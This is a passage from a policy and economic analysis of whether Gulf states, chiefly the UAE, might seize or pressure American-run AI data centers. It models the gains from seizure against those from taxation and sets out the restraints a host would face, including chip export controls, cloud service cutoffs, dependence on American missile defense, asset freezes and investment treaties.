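It was unclear who would own the American companies' share. G42 might own the whole cluster and give those companies the exclusive right to rent their part of it. The UAE could then take the chips away from those companies without expropriation, because G42 could break the leases.

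### Which parts the host could hold

| Part | Usual owner | Could the host hold it? | Would it work the next day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Local landlord or developer | Yes | Yes |
| Power supply | Host's utility or the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Chips | Cloud company, AI company or local partner | Yes | Only with the operator's passwords |
| Network links | Telecom companies | Only inside its borders | Yes for local users |
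| Operating software | Chipmaker and cloud company | Installed copies only | Partly |
| Staff | None (the operator employs them) | Only those willing to stay | Doubtful |
| Model weights | AI developer | Only if it gets an unencrypted copy | Yes, with such a copy |
| Customer data | Customers | The disks, but often not the keys | Mostly not |

The host state may already own the land under a data center. *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (Hajjaji, 2025) explains that most data centers in the Middle East stand on land held under long-term rights of use, and that foreigners from outside the Gulf can't own land in some areas. But land and buildings are a small part of the investment. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that computing equipment accounts for the large majority of capital spending.

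The host's position is strongest on electricity. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). In Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy's financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost it. A government that can connect a site quickly therefore has something valuable to sell, but it already has this ability and would not gain more of it by seizing a data center.

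The chips are worth far more than the building. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that some of Nvidia's chips are portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's much larger chips are harder to steal. If the operator's staff left, the host's technicians would be unable to log in to the machines. They could probably wipe them and install free software, but getting thousands of chips to work together on one large model requires skill and might take weeks.

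Some of the software requires a paid license. For businesses that use Nvidia's tools for building AI models, the license costs at least $4,500 per chip per year, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026), or at least $450 million a year for 100,000 chips. A government that had just seized the chips might not worry about the license, but it would lose the support that came with it.

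A data center needs far fewer workers than the Abadan refinery did, although many of the engineers who maintain its software may work in another country. The UAE and Saudi Arabia require companies to hire their citizens, including for a growing number of technical and managerial jobs. The UAE also has its own experienced operator, G42's subsidiary Khazna, which has more than 70% of the national data center market, according to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025). The UAE is therefore better prepared to run a seized facility than Iran was in 1951, when hardly any Iranians had held senior posts at Abadan.

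An open seizure is a poor way to get model weights, which could be the most valuable thing in the building. Developers can encrypt the stored file and keep the key elsewhere. While a model is running, its weights are in the chips' memory, which is erased when the power is cut. Secret copying would give the owner less warning, and Brookings lists both theft and covert access among the risks. Any copy would lose much of its value once the developer released a better model.

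Even without the owner's weights, the host could run models that anyone may download. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes China as the leader in such models. Customer data would be less useful to the host. Gulf laws may require companies to store some health, financial and government data locally, so a sudden seizure could disrupt the host's own hospitals and banks first.

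### Who runs data centers abroad

Few host states have a company like Khazna. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, gathered public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects described as AI projects, American companies accounted for 56% of investment and local companies outside China for 19%, while the remaining 25% was in projects with no known operator.

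Among projects with a known operator, American companies ran those that accounted for about three-quarters of the AI investment. In most of these places, a seizure would probably drive away the company that knew how to run the site. The three-quarters figure is rough because the survey relied on public reports and stopped in the third quarter of 2024, before the Abu Dhabi deal. The survey also recorded each site's operator, which is not always its owner.

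Even the locally run sites depended on American technology. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs.

### Seizure and its milder forms

A host could seize the site outright or get many of the same benefits through creeping expropriation, which would leave the chips in their owner's name.

A host state could order the operator to serve local users first. Yew and colleagues note that OpenAI and its partners have said they will work to give Norwegian startups and researchers priority at a planned site in Norway. A government could present compulsory priority as a small extension of such a promise. The owner would lose whatever foreign customers would have paid for the same computing time, and it would lose more if the government also fixed the price.

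A host could also demand access to the data or the machines. Brookings points out that governments, including close allies, may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. American law can also require American companies to hand over data they store abroad, so an operator might receive conflicting orders from two governments. Some commentators have proposed "data embassies", which would put data stored in the Gulf under American jurisdiction. That would give the company a legal argument, but the host's police could still enter the building.

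New taxes would be simpler than seizure. The UAE introduced a corporate tax of 9% in 2023, which leaves plenty of room for an increase. The owner's main defense would be to ship its chips elsewhere. A refinery owner can't move its plant this way, so Vernon's obsolescing bargain applies less strongly to a data center. The owner also has to keep buying new chips, which gives it another chance to bargain every few years.

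A host that planned to pressure the owner would therefore want to ban the removal of chips first. Such a ban could let the host keep the chips even though the owner retained legal title. In 2022, a similar ban was enough for Russia to keep foreign-owned aircraft leased to its airlines.

### Who has warned about this

Just Security suggested in 2025 that Gulf states could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or "even try to seize control of the chips". They might do so if they thought the United States was not keeping its side of the deal, or if AI became so important that they wanted more control over it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave Arab News the same warning that September. He also expected the Gulf states to depend on foreign chips for the foreseeable future.

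Brookings is more concerned about slow dependency. If American companies come to rely on data centers abroad, the host gains leverage it could use in a diplomatic dispute, and moving out would be expensive. The threat of interference might then be enough, without a seizure. The paper sets out questions for nine months of further research and does not estimate how likely any of this is. Neither analysis reports that a Gulf government has threatened a seizure.

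### What 100,000 seized chips would earn

Suppose a host state seizes 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and can't get any more. The median listed price for renting a B300 in early November 2026 was $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 an hour when reserved in advance, according to the *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026). At $5 an hour per chip, rented around the clock, the cluster would bring in about $4.4 billion a year.

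The plans for the Abu Dhabi campus work out to 2 kilowatts per chip, so this cluster would need 200 megawatts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $140 million a year. If all the running costs come to $0.4 billion, the yearly net income, R, is $4 billion. That is probably too high, because a customer renting thousands of chips would negotiate a discount. Based on Stargate UAE's budget, 200 megawatts should also cost about $6 billion to build, so an income of $4 billion a year would recover the investment in 18 months, which is rare for a project of that size.

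The rent for a particular chip can fall quickly. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average price for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, of $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026, a fall of about 30% a year. If the B300's rent falls at the same rate, 10% of the chips fail each year without being replaced, and running costs shrink in proportion to revenue, each year's income would be 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the previous year's.

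| Year after seizure | Working chips | Rent per hour | Net income if all are rented | Net income if half are rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | $5.00 | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 2 | 90,000 | $3.50 | $2.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 3 | 81,000 | $2.45 | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 4 | 73,000 | $1.72 | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 5 | 66,000 | $1.20 | $0.6 billion | $0.3 billion |

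Without a seizure, the owner would keep replacing its chips, so R would stay at about $4 billion. The UAE's 9% tax would take at most $0.36 billion of that. Land rent and some profit on the electricity might bring the host's yearly receipts, T, to $0.5 billion.

The host should seize if s × R − P is greater than T. If the host rents out every chip, s starts at 1 and drops to 0.16 by the fifth year. At a discount rate of 10%, leaving the first year undiscounted, the income from the seized cluster is worth $9.4 billion today, and the payments the host gives up are worth $5.5 billion. Seizure therefore leaves the host $3.9 billion better off before penalties. A penalty, P, of about $350 million a year would cancel that gain.

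If the host can rent out only half the chips, the rental income is worth $4.7 billion, and the host loses money even if nobody punishes it. To break even, it would need to keep about 59% of the working chips rented. A leader who expected to leave office soon might still be tempted, because they would give less weight to later years. At a discount rate of 30%, the half-used cluster is worth $3.9 billion and the lost payments only $2.2 billion.

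The host could make more money by raising taxes than by seizing the data center. If it doubled its receipts to $1 billion a year and the owner stayed, they would be worth $11 billion, discounted at 10%. That is more than the seized cluster would earn even with every chip rented, and the host would not have to find engineers or customers. The owner would still have $3 billion a year to cover new chips and profit.

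These results depend heavily on rents, which don't always fall. According to SemiAnalysis, the H100's price hardly changed between July 2025 and March 2026. Sarı finds that the median rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although part of the rise may come from more expensive models entering the market. The price gap between newer and older chips can also widen. The investor Tunguz reported in 2026 that Nvidia's B200 cost $1.80 an hour more than the older H200, up from 28 cents more the previous November.

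If the B300's rent stayed at $5 and only breakdowns reduced the income, a fully rented cluster would be worth $22 billion. The host would then break even with a quarter of the working chips in use. A long chip shortage could therefore encourage seizures, much as high oil prices have.

The UAE's G42 could reportedly buy 100,000 chips in a single year. Seizing that many would gain the UAE one year's supply and put its supply in all later years at risk. The temptation would grow as the campus filled up, because the UAE could take more chips and might have fewer future deliveries to lose.

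If the United States banned or taxed new data centers that its companies build abroad, a host might have less future investment to lose by seizing the existing ones. *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* (Morales, 2026) reports that the president is also considering a "tremendous tax" on such projects as an alternative to a ban.

### Compared with a refinery and a canal

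Yew and colleagues compare today's sales of "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems that companies promise will be under a country's own control, with the oil concessions of the last century. They acknowledge limits to the comparison. Oil companies came to extract a resource the host already had, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing one. Oil is also found only in certain places, while companies say any country can develop AI.

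These differences affect what a state would gain from a seizure, although the paper is about how companies sell AI, not about seizure. Iran still had its oil when the Abadan refinery was idle, and Egypt's canal was still the shortest sea route between Europe and Asia. A government that seized a data center would gain imported machines and would have to import their replacements.

The machines would also wear out or become outdated sooner than a refinery or a canal. Abadan had been refining oil for nearly 40 years when Iran took it, and the Suez Canal was 87 years old when Egypt seized it in 1956. In the example above, a chip's rent falls by about three-quarters in four years. Egypt could wait for the shipowners to come back, but a state that seized a cluster would lose a large part of the cluster's value during even a one-year boycott.

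Customers could also leave a seized data center more easily than ships could abandon the Suez Canal. Ships that avoided the canal had to sail around Africa, but a company training an AI model can use chips almost anywhere. Distance matters more for answering users' questions, because it causes delays, so the host would have a better chance of keeping nearby customers who need computing for that purpose. CSIS points out that a country cannot control the supply of compute by capturing a single place.

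In other ways, a data center would be easier to exploit than a refinery. Its output needs no tankers, and local users don't need an international cable to reach it. AIOC could sue over a cargo of oil by arguing that the oil had come from its wells. The result of a computation usually carries no sign of which chips produced it, so a data center's former owner would find it harder to pursue the buyers.

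The home market might also be large enough. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has predicted that the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will be enough to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced AI models. If so, local users could fill at most a fifth of the full 5-gigawatt campus, but they might easily fill the 200-megawatt cluster in the example. The UAE's position would then be closer to Mexico's in 1938 than to Iran's in 1951. However, Ellison was promoting a project in which Oracle is a partner, and his prediction depends on access to advanced models, which a seizure might cut off.

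Middle Eastern oil producers still depended on foreign expertise after nationalization, according to Yew and colleagues. Their workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machinery, while the engineering and research stayed abroad. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and Yew and colleagues worry that courses like these teach people to use one company's products. Such training would help a host state run a seized cluster for a few years, but not design replacement chips.

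A government might still seize a data center for political reasons, which are the V in the earlier inequality. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described a country's data as a natural resource that foreigners should not take away, refine and sell back. Iranians had a similar complaint about AIOC, which charged them high prices for products made from their own oil. A leader who made the same complaint about an AI company could win support for a seizure even if the chips earned the country very little.

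## What holds a host back from seizing AI data centers

The UAE gets its most advanced AI chips from American companies, so the most obvious penalty for seizing an American data center would be an end to those sales. The host might also lose the software and engineers that keep the chips running, American military protection, and money it has invested abroad.

### Control of future chips

A government can control chip exports by requiring the seller to get a license. In the United States, the Department of Commerce can approve an order, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as security checks or a ban on certain customers. This gives Washington something to bargain with before every shipment.

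Withholding chips gave the United States leverage over the UAE for a time. The Biden administration cut off the Gulf's access to the most advanced chips in late 2023. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes how G42, under American pressure, sold its stakes in some Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the Commerce Department did not approve large sales until November 2025, when it let G42 and the Saudi company Humain buy 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The approval came with security and reporting conditions and covered far fewer chips than G42 had wanted. The department had reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges first.

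On 14 July 2026 the department gave up most of this when a new rule moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export category that includes longstanding NATO allies. Emirati companies can now buy millions of advanced chips without the old security conditions. Just Security argues that Washington gave away a valuable asset for very little. Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned, but the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments.

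Washington can still stop the sales by changing the rule again, and the UAE could lose its new status within days. On 16 November 2026 the department filed a rule requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-headquartered buyers. The rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

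The July rule mainly removed Washington's milder penalties. Under the license system, officials could hold up one shipment until the UAE dropped a demand. Now they would have to demote a close ally in public, which is hard to justify if the host has only raised a tax or ordered an operator to serve local users first. The Hickenlooper Amendment had the same problem, since it put a country's whole aid program at risk over a single telephone company.

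A chip cutoff would also take years to do its full damage. Suppose the Abu Dhabi campus held its full 2.5 million chips, and a fifth, or 500,000, wore out every year. If sales stopped, the UAE would have 2 million left after one year and 1.5 million after two. A host at an earlier stage would feel the loss sooner, because most of its chips would still be on order.

Smuggling could supply some of the chips a host would need after a seizure. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips had reached China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate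 would cover about 28% of what a full Abu Dhabi campus needs each year. A country smaller than China and under close watch would probably get fewer chips.

Chinese companies can't freely buy the best American chips, so they might also be eager customers for the seized ones. The November rule requires a license for chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Its aim, according to a notice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), is to stop anyone from using data centers in third countries to get around the export restrictions. The rule seems to depend on who the customer is, so it should cover the UAE too. But the penalty for breaking it is losing access to American chips, which a host that had seized a data center would probably have lost already. Idemitsu was in a similar position when it bought Iranian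 oil after the big American companies had cut off its supplies.

Washington might also hesitate to punish the UAE. The country supported the United States in its war with Iran, and Just Security points out that President Trump's family has financial ties to G42's royal owner through a cryptocurrency firm.

A government that can buy millions of chips has less reason to take someone else's. The July rule therefore probably made a seizure less likely in the short run, though it left Washington with less warning and fewer ways to respond if relations with the UAE worsened.

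### Software, cloud services and staff

An American cloud company could act faster than the Commerce Department. The company's control software checks logins and assigns work to each machine, and its engineers can usually manage that software from another country. They could cancel passwords and close accounts within hours.

In July 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Microsoft still had a large business in India to protect, so it had more reason to back down than a company would if the host had just seized its data center.

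A seizure might harm the host's own public services first. People in Abu Dhabi renew licenses, register cars and use health services through TAMM, a platform that G42 built with Microsoft and OpenAI, according to CSIS. If Microsoft and OpenAI withdrew, the government would have to move the platform to other software while people were still trying to use it. A host planning a seizure could move such services beforehand, but the companies might notice.

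The host could wipe the seized machines and take them off the network, but it would then need people to run them. Just Security cites an estimate that the UAE educated only about 15% of its AI workers itself, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and Singapore and over 90% in Israel. Many of the others could leave, as the Suez Canal pilots did in 1956. Some would stay for good pay, and G42 could hire more, but the UAE is more exposed to a walkout than its ability to build data centers might suggest.

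### Can the maker switch the chips off?

Nvidia says it cannot shut down its customers' machines. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could use them too. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier over suspected security risks in its chips. The company has a commercial reason to say this, but no one has publicly shown that it can shut the machines down. A host planning a seizure would probably assume that the chips would keep working.

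Location checks are closer to reality. The simplest technical method is to send the chip a message from a server at a known place and time the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometers away. Delays in the network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer.

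The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require tracking of advanced chips, which could rely on signals like these, inspections, or statements from the companies. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In November the Senate was still considering whether to add the bill to its annual defense act.

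On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced on its own initiative that it would require non-American "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify where their chips are. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far, about 4% of the number the Abu Dhabi campus could hold.

Location checks would do little to deter a seizure, because the chips would stay in the building where they were supposed to be. The checks would be more useful afterwards, if the host tried to sell the chips abroad or bring in smuggled replacements. To deter a seizure, chips would have to stop working unless someone outside the country regularly renewed their permission to run, as researchers have proposed. A seized cluster of these chips would become useless within weeks unless someone broke the protection, but foreign customers would have to accept that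 Washington could also disable chips they had bought legitimately.

### American protection and money abroad

The UAE depends heavily on the United States for missile defense. It uses American Patriot and THAAD batteries and needs American interceptors to reload them. During an Iranian attack, a few weeks' delay in resupply could do far more harm than a few years without new chips.

But Washington could not easily withhold that protection. American forces use Al Dhafra air base in Abu Dhabi, so leaving the country undefended would endanger them too. The UAE may also come to value American protection less. Just Security observes that the AI deals did not secure the Gulf in the way some had expected, and that Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are dealing with the consequences of a US-led war. A government that thought its American ties were drawing missile attacks might be more willing to risk those ties.

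Other hosts need American protection much less. India, where Google has committed $15 billion to an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, does not rely on American troops or air defenses.

A host also risks losing access to money it holds abroad, a restraint that gets less attention. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the sovereign wealth funds that Sheikh Tahnoun controls at $1.5 trillion. Freezing just 1% of that would tie up $15 billion, nearly four times the $3.9 billion the host gained, before penalties, from seizing a fully rented cluster in the earlier example. An American president can order a freeze in a day, as the United States did with Egyptian funds in 1956.

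The host may get frozen money back, and much of the $1.5 trillion is outside the United States. The UAE could also move money out before a seizure, although large withdrawals would be hard to hide and selling big stakes in private companies takes months. The threat of a freeze therefore works best against a rich host with large investments in the data center owner's home country, and would hardly affect a poor one.

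### Treaties for an asset that ages quickly

Investment treaties may protect a data center owner's shares, loans, leases, permits and grid connection rights as well as its buildings, according to *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a guide for investors by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The guide cites *Bear Creek Mining v. Peru*, in which local protests led Peru to revoke a decree that a Canadian silver project needed, and a tribunal ruled that the revocation was expropriation.

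The United States has no treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or India that would let an American company take the host to arbitration. The company could instead invest through a subsidiary in a country that has such a treaty with the host, as Britain does with the UAE. Quinn Emanuel warns that it must do this before a dispute is foreseeable, or the tribunal may treat the claim as an abuse.

If different companies own the chips and the building, and the chips' owner has no treaty protection, the treaty may cover only the much cheaper building. Some treaties also let a state take measures for its security, and a host that seized AI chips would almost certainly cite security as its reason.

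Even a successful claim would come too late to save the investment. Tribunals normally award money rather than ordering the host to return the site. Occidental waited ten years for payment from Ecuador, about twice as long as AI chips stay competitive. The award would still be worth having, because tribunals usually value an asset at what it was worth around the time of the seizure. But the two sides would argue fiercely over that value, since forecasts of chip rents vary widely.

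Insurance would cover only a small part of the loss, because the DFC's $1 billion limit is a sixth of what the 200-megawatt site in the earlier example would cost. Insurance also deters a host only if the host expects to repay the insurer.

### Data embassies

Estonia opened the first data embassy in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that bars Luxembourg's officials from entering without permission. The embassy holds copies of important state records so that Estonia's government could keep working if an enemy occupied the country or destroyed its servers at home.

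According to CSIS, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have proposed "digital embassies" that would let foreign companies as well as governments keep their data and systems under their own national laws. A 2025 Saudi draft law set out several versions, including one for data centers used only by a foreign government.

Such an agreement could give the host more to lose from a seizure. If it were a treaty between governments, the host would be breaking a promise to another state, not just to a company, and undermining a kind of protection it might want for its own data abroad. The host would face these consequences immediately, since no tribunal would have to rule first.

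However, a legal promise is weakest when relations between the two governments have collapsed, and that is also when a seizure is most likely. Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 with their government's support, even though the law protecting embassies was among the clearest and most widely accepted parts of international law. A data embassy therefore also needs technical protection, such as encryption keys kept in its home country, though even that would not stop the host from seizing the chips.

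### Who depends on whom

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in May 2025 that the United States had spent half a century trying to free itself from Middle Eastern oil and should not become dependent on the region again for AI. They worried that if one American company used cheap Gulf energy and capital, its rivals would feel they had to follow. They would have let American companies build some data centers with partners such as G42, but kept the largest and most advanced ones out of the region. They also wanted to limit Emirati companies to enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. They preferred to look for extra electricity in Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway.

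According to CSIS, American companies and the Gulf depend on each other, but unequally. The companies need the Gulf's energy and money to expand quickly, and the Gulf needs American technology to build an economy that can outlast oil. CSIS adds that Washington gives up some control over the rules when it exports the technology, because the host decides how people may use it.

Supporters of the deals think selling the hosts more American technology will bind them to the United States. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued in 2025 that refusing to sell chips to the Gulf would push those countries toward China. Once a country's engineers have learned American tools and its ministries run on American software, changing supplier is slow and expensive. The TAMM platform is an example of this dependence.

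One measure of each side's dependence is how long it would need to replace the other. Before the war, connecting a new 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to Just Security. An American company that lost a site could therefore replace it in roughly two years, if it could find the electricity and the chips. The UAE could not build its own advanced chip industry in two years, and probably not in ten. For now the supporters have the stronger case, because the host has more to lose.

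The balance could shift as American companies put more of their machines in one place. If delay costs more than $500 million a year per 100 megawatts, as estimated earlier, losing their four-fifths of a fully built 5-gigawatt campus for two years would cost American companies at least $40 billion. Threatening to interfere with the campus would therefore give the UAE considerable leverage in a dispute with the US government, even if it would be foolish to carry out the threat. This reason alone makes Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's advice to keep the largest sites elsewhere sensible.

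### Missiles and taxes

So far, Iran has done more damage to American data centers in the Gulf than any host has. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, Iran retaliated against the Gulf monarchies, and data centers in Bahrain and the UAE were among its first targets. Just Security reports that Amazon's cloud servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in late July. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also released a video threatening the Stargate UAE campus.

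The war has made the Gulf less attractive even for sites that haven't been hit. Just Security assumes a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment per year. For a $6 billion site, the insurance would cost $30 million a year. Under these assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

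Attacks on undersea cables can also cut off a data center without damaging it. According to CSIS, damage to four cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. A host that seized a data center and wanted to rent it to foreign customers would need those cables too.

War both lowers and raises the risk of seizure. It makes the UAE more dependent on American interceptors and any seized chips less valuable, since Iran might destroy them. But a government under attack may want every machine it can get for its own defense. It could take temporary control of a data center under emergency powers, much as the Dutch government did with Nexperia, and find it hard to give the machines back.

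American companies also face sudden changes of policy at home. On 20 November 2026, Trump threatened to tax or ban new data centers abroad, only four months after his administration opened chip sales to the UAE. He said he hadn't yet told his officials, and ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) notes that he gave no details. According to Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026), Trump also said he would not allow a planned data center in Finland, one of the countries Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had recommended.

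The tax may never happen. Congress has the power to tax, as Bragg (2026) points out in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, and Democrats had just won control of Congress in the midterm elections. No bill or order to carry out the threat appears to have followed by early December.

A threat can weaken the restraints on a host even if it is never carried out. In the example of Thomas and Worrall's model, the host receives 30 a year and could seize 100. If it values next year's dollar at 80 cents, all the payments together are worth 150 to it, so it leaves the asset alone. Now suppose Washington imposes no tax, but the host sees a 20% chance each year that Washington will end the investment for good. Next year's dollar is then worth only 64 cents to the host, the payments are worth about 83, and it does better by seizing the 100.

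### When the restraints might fail

Most of these restraints depend on the host wanting to be rich and secure in ten years' time. A government that thought its survival would soon depend on AI might weigh them differently. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy mention that Sheikh Tahnoun is reportedly a "true believer" that AI will soon match or exceed people at every task. In the earlier example, a host that could rent out only half the seized chips ended up $0.8 billion worse off before penalties. A government that feared for its survival would care little about such a loss if the chips could help it defend itself.

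A host that seized a data center would still have to rely on the chips and software it had taken, which would soon be out of date. If AI were decisive enough to make seizure worthwhile, Washington would think so too, and it might use force or disable the site rather than let the host keep it. Companies would probably also stop sending their best models abroad well before AI became that decisive. The most dangerous time might be just before an expected American export ban, because a host about to lose its future chips anyway would lose nothing more by seizing the ones already on its territory.

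The restraints would also weaken if another country, most likely China, could supply chips as good as the American ones. In 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged that China could not make enough advanced chips for itself, let alone export them on a large scale. But CSIS considers China a real alternative for the Gulf because its exports come with fewer restrictions.

Seizure can be worthwhile even if the host's substitute for American chips is worse. Suppose the host values its future access to American chips at $10 billion and would gain $3.9 billion from a seizure if it faced no penalties. With no substitute, losing that access would make the seizure a clear mistake. If Chinese chips were 50% as useful for the same money, the host would lose $5 billion by switching, still more than it would gain. If they were 70% as useful, it would lose $3 billion, which is less than it would gain.

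Switching to Chinese chips would also take time. Engineers would have to rewrite software made for Nvidia's chips, and the building might need different power and cooling equipment. China might demand full payment before delivery, having seen how the host treated its last supplier.
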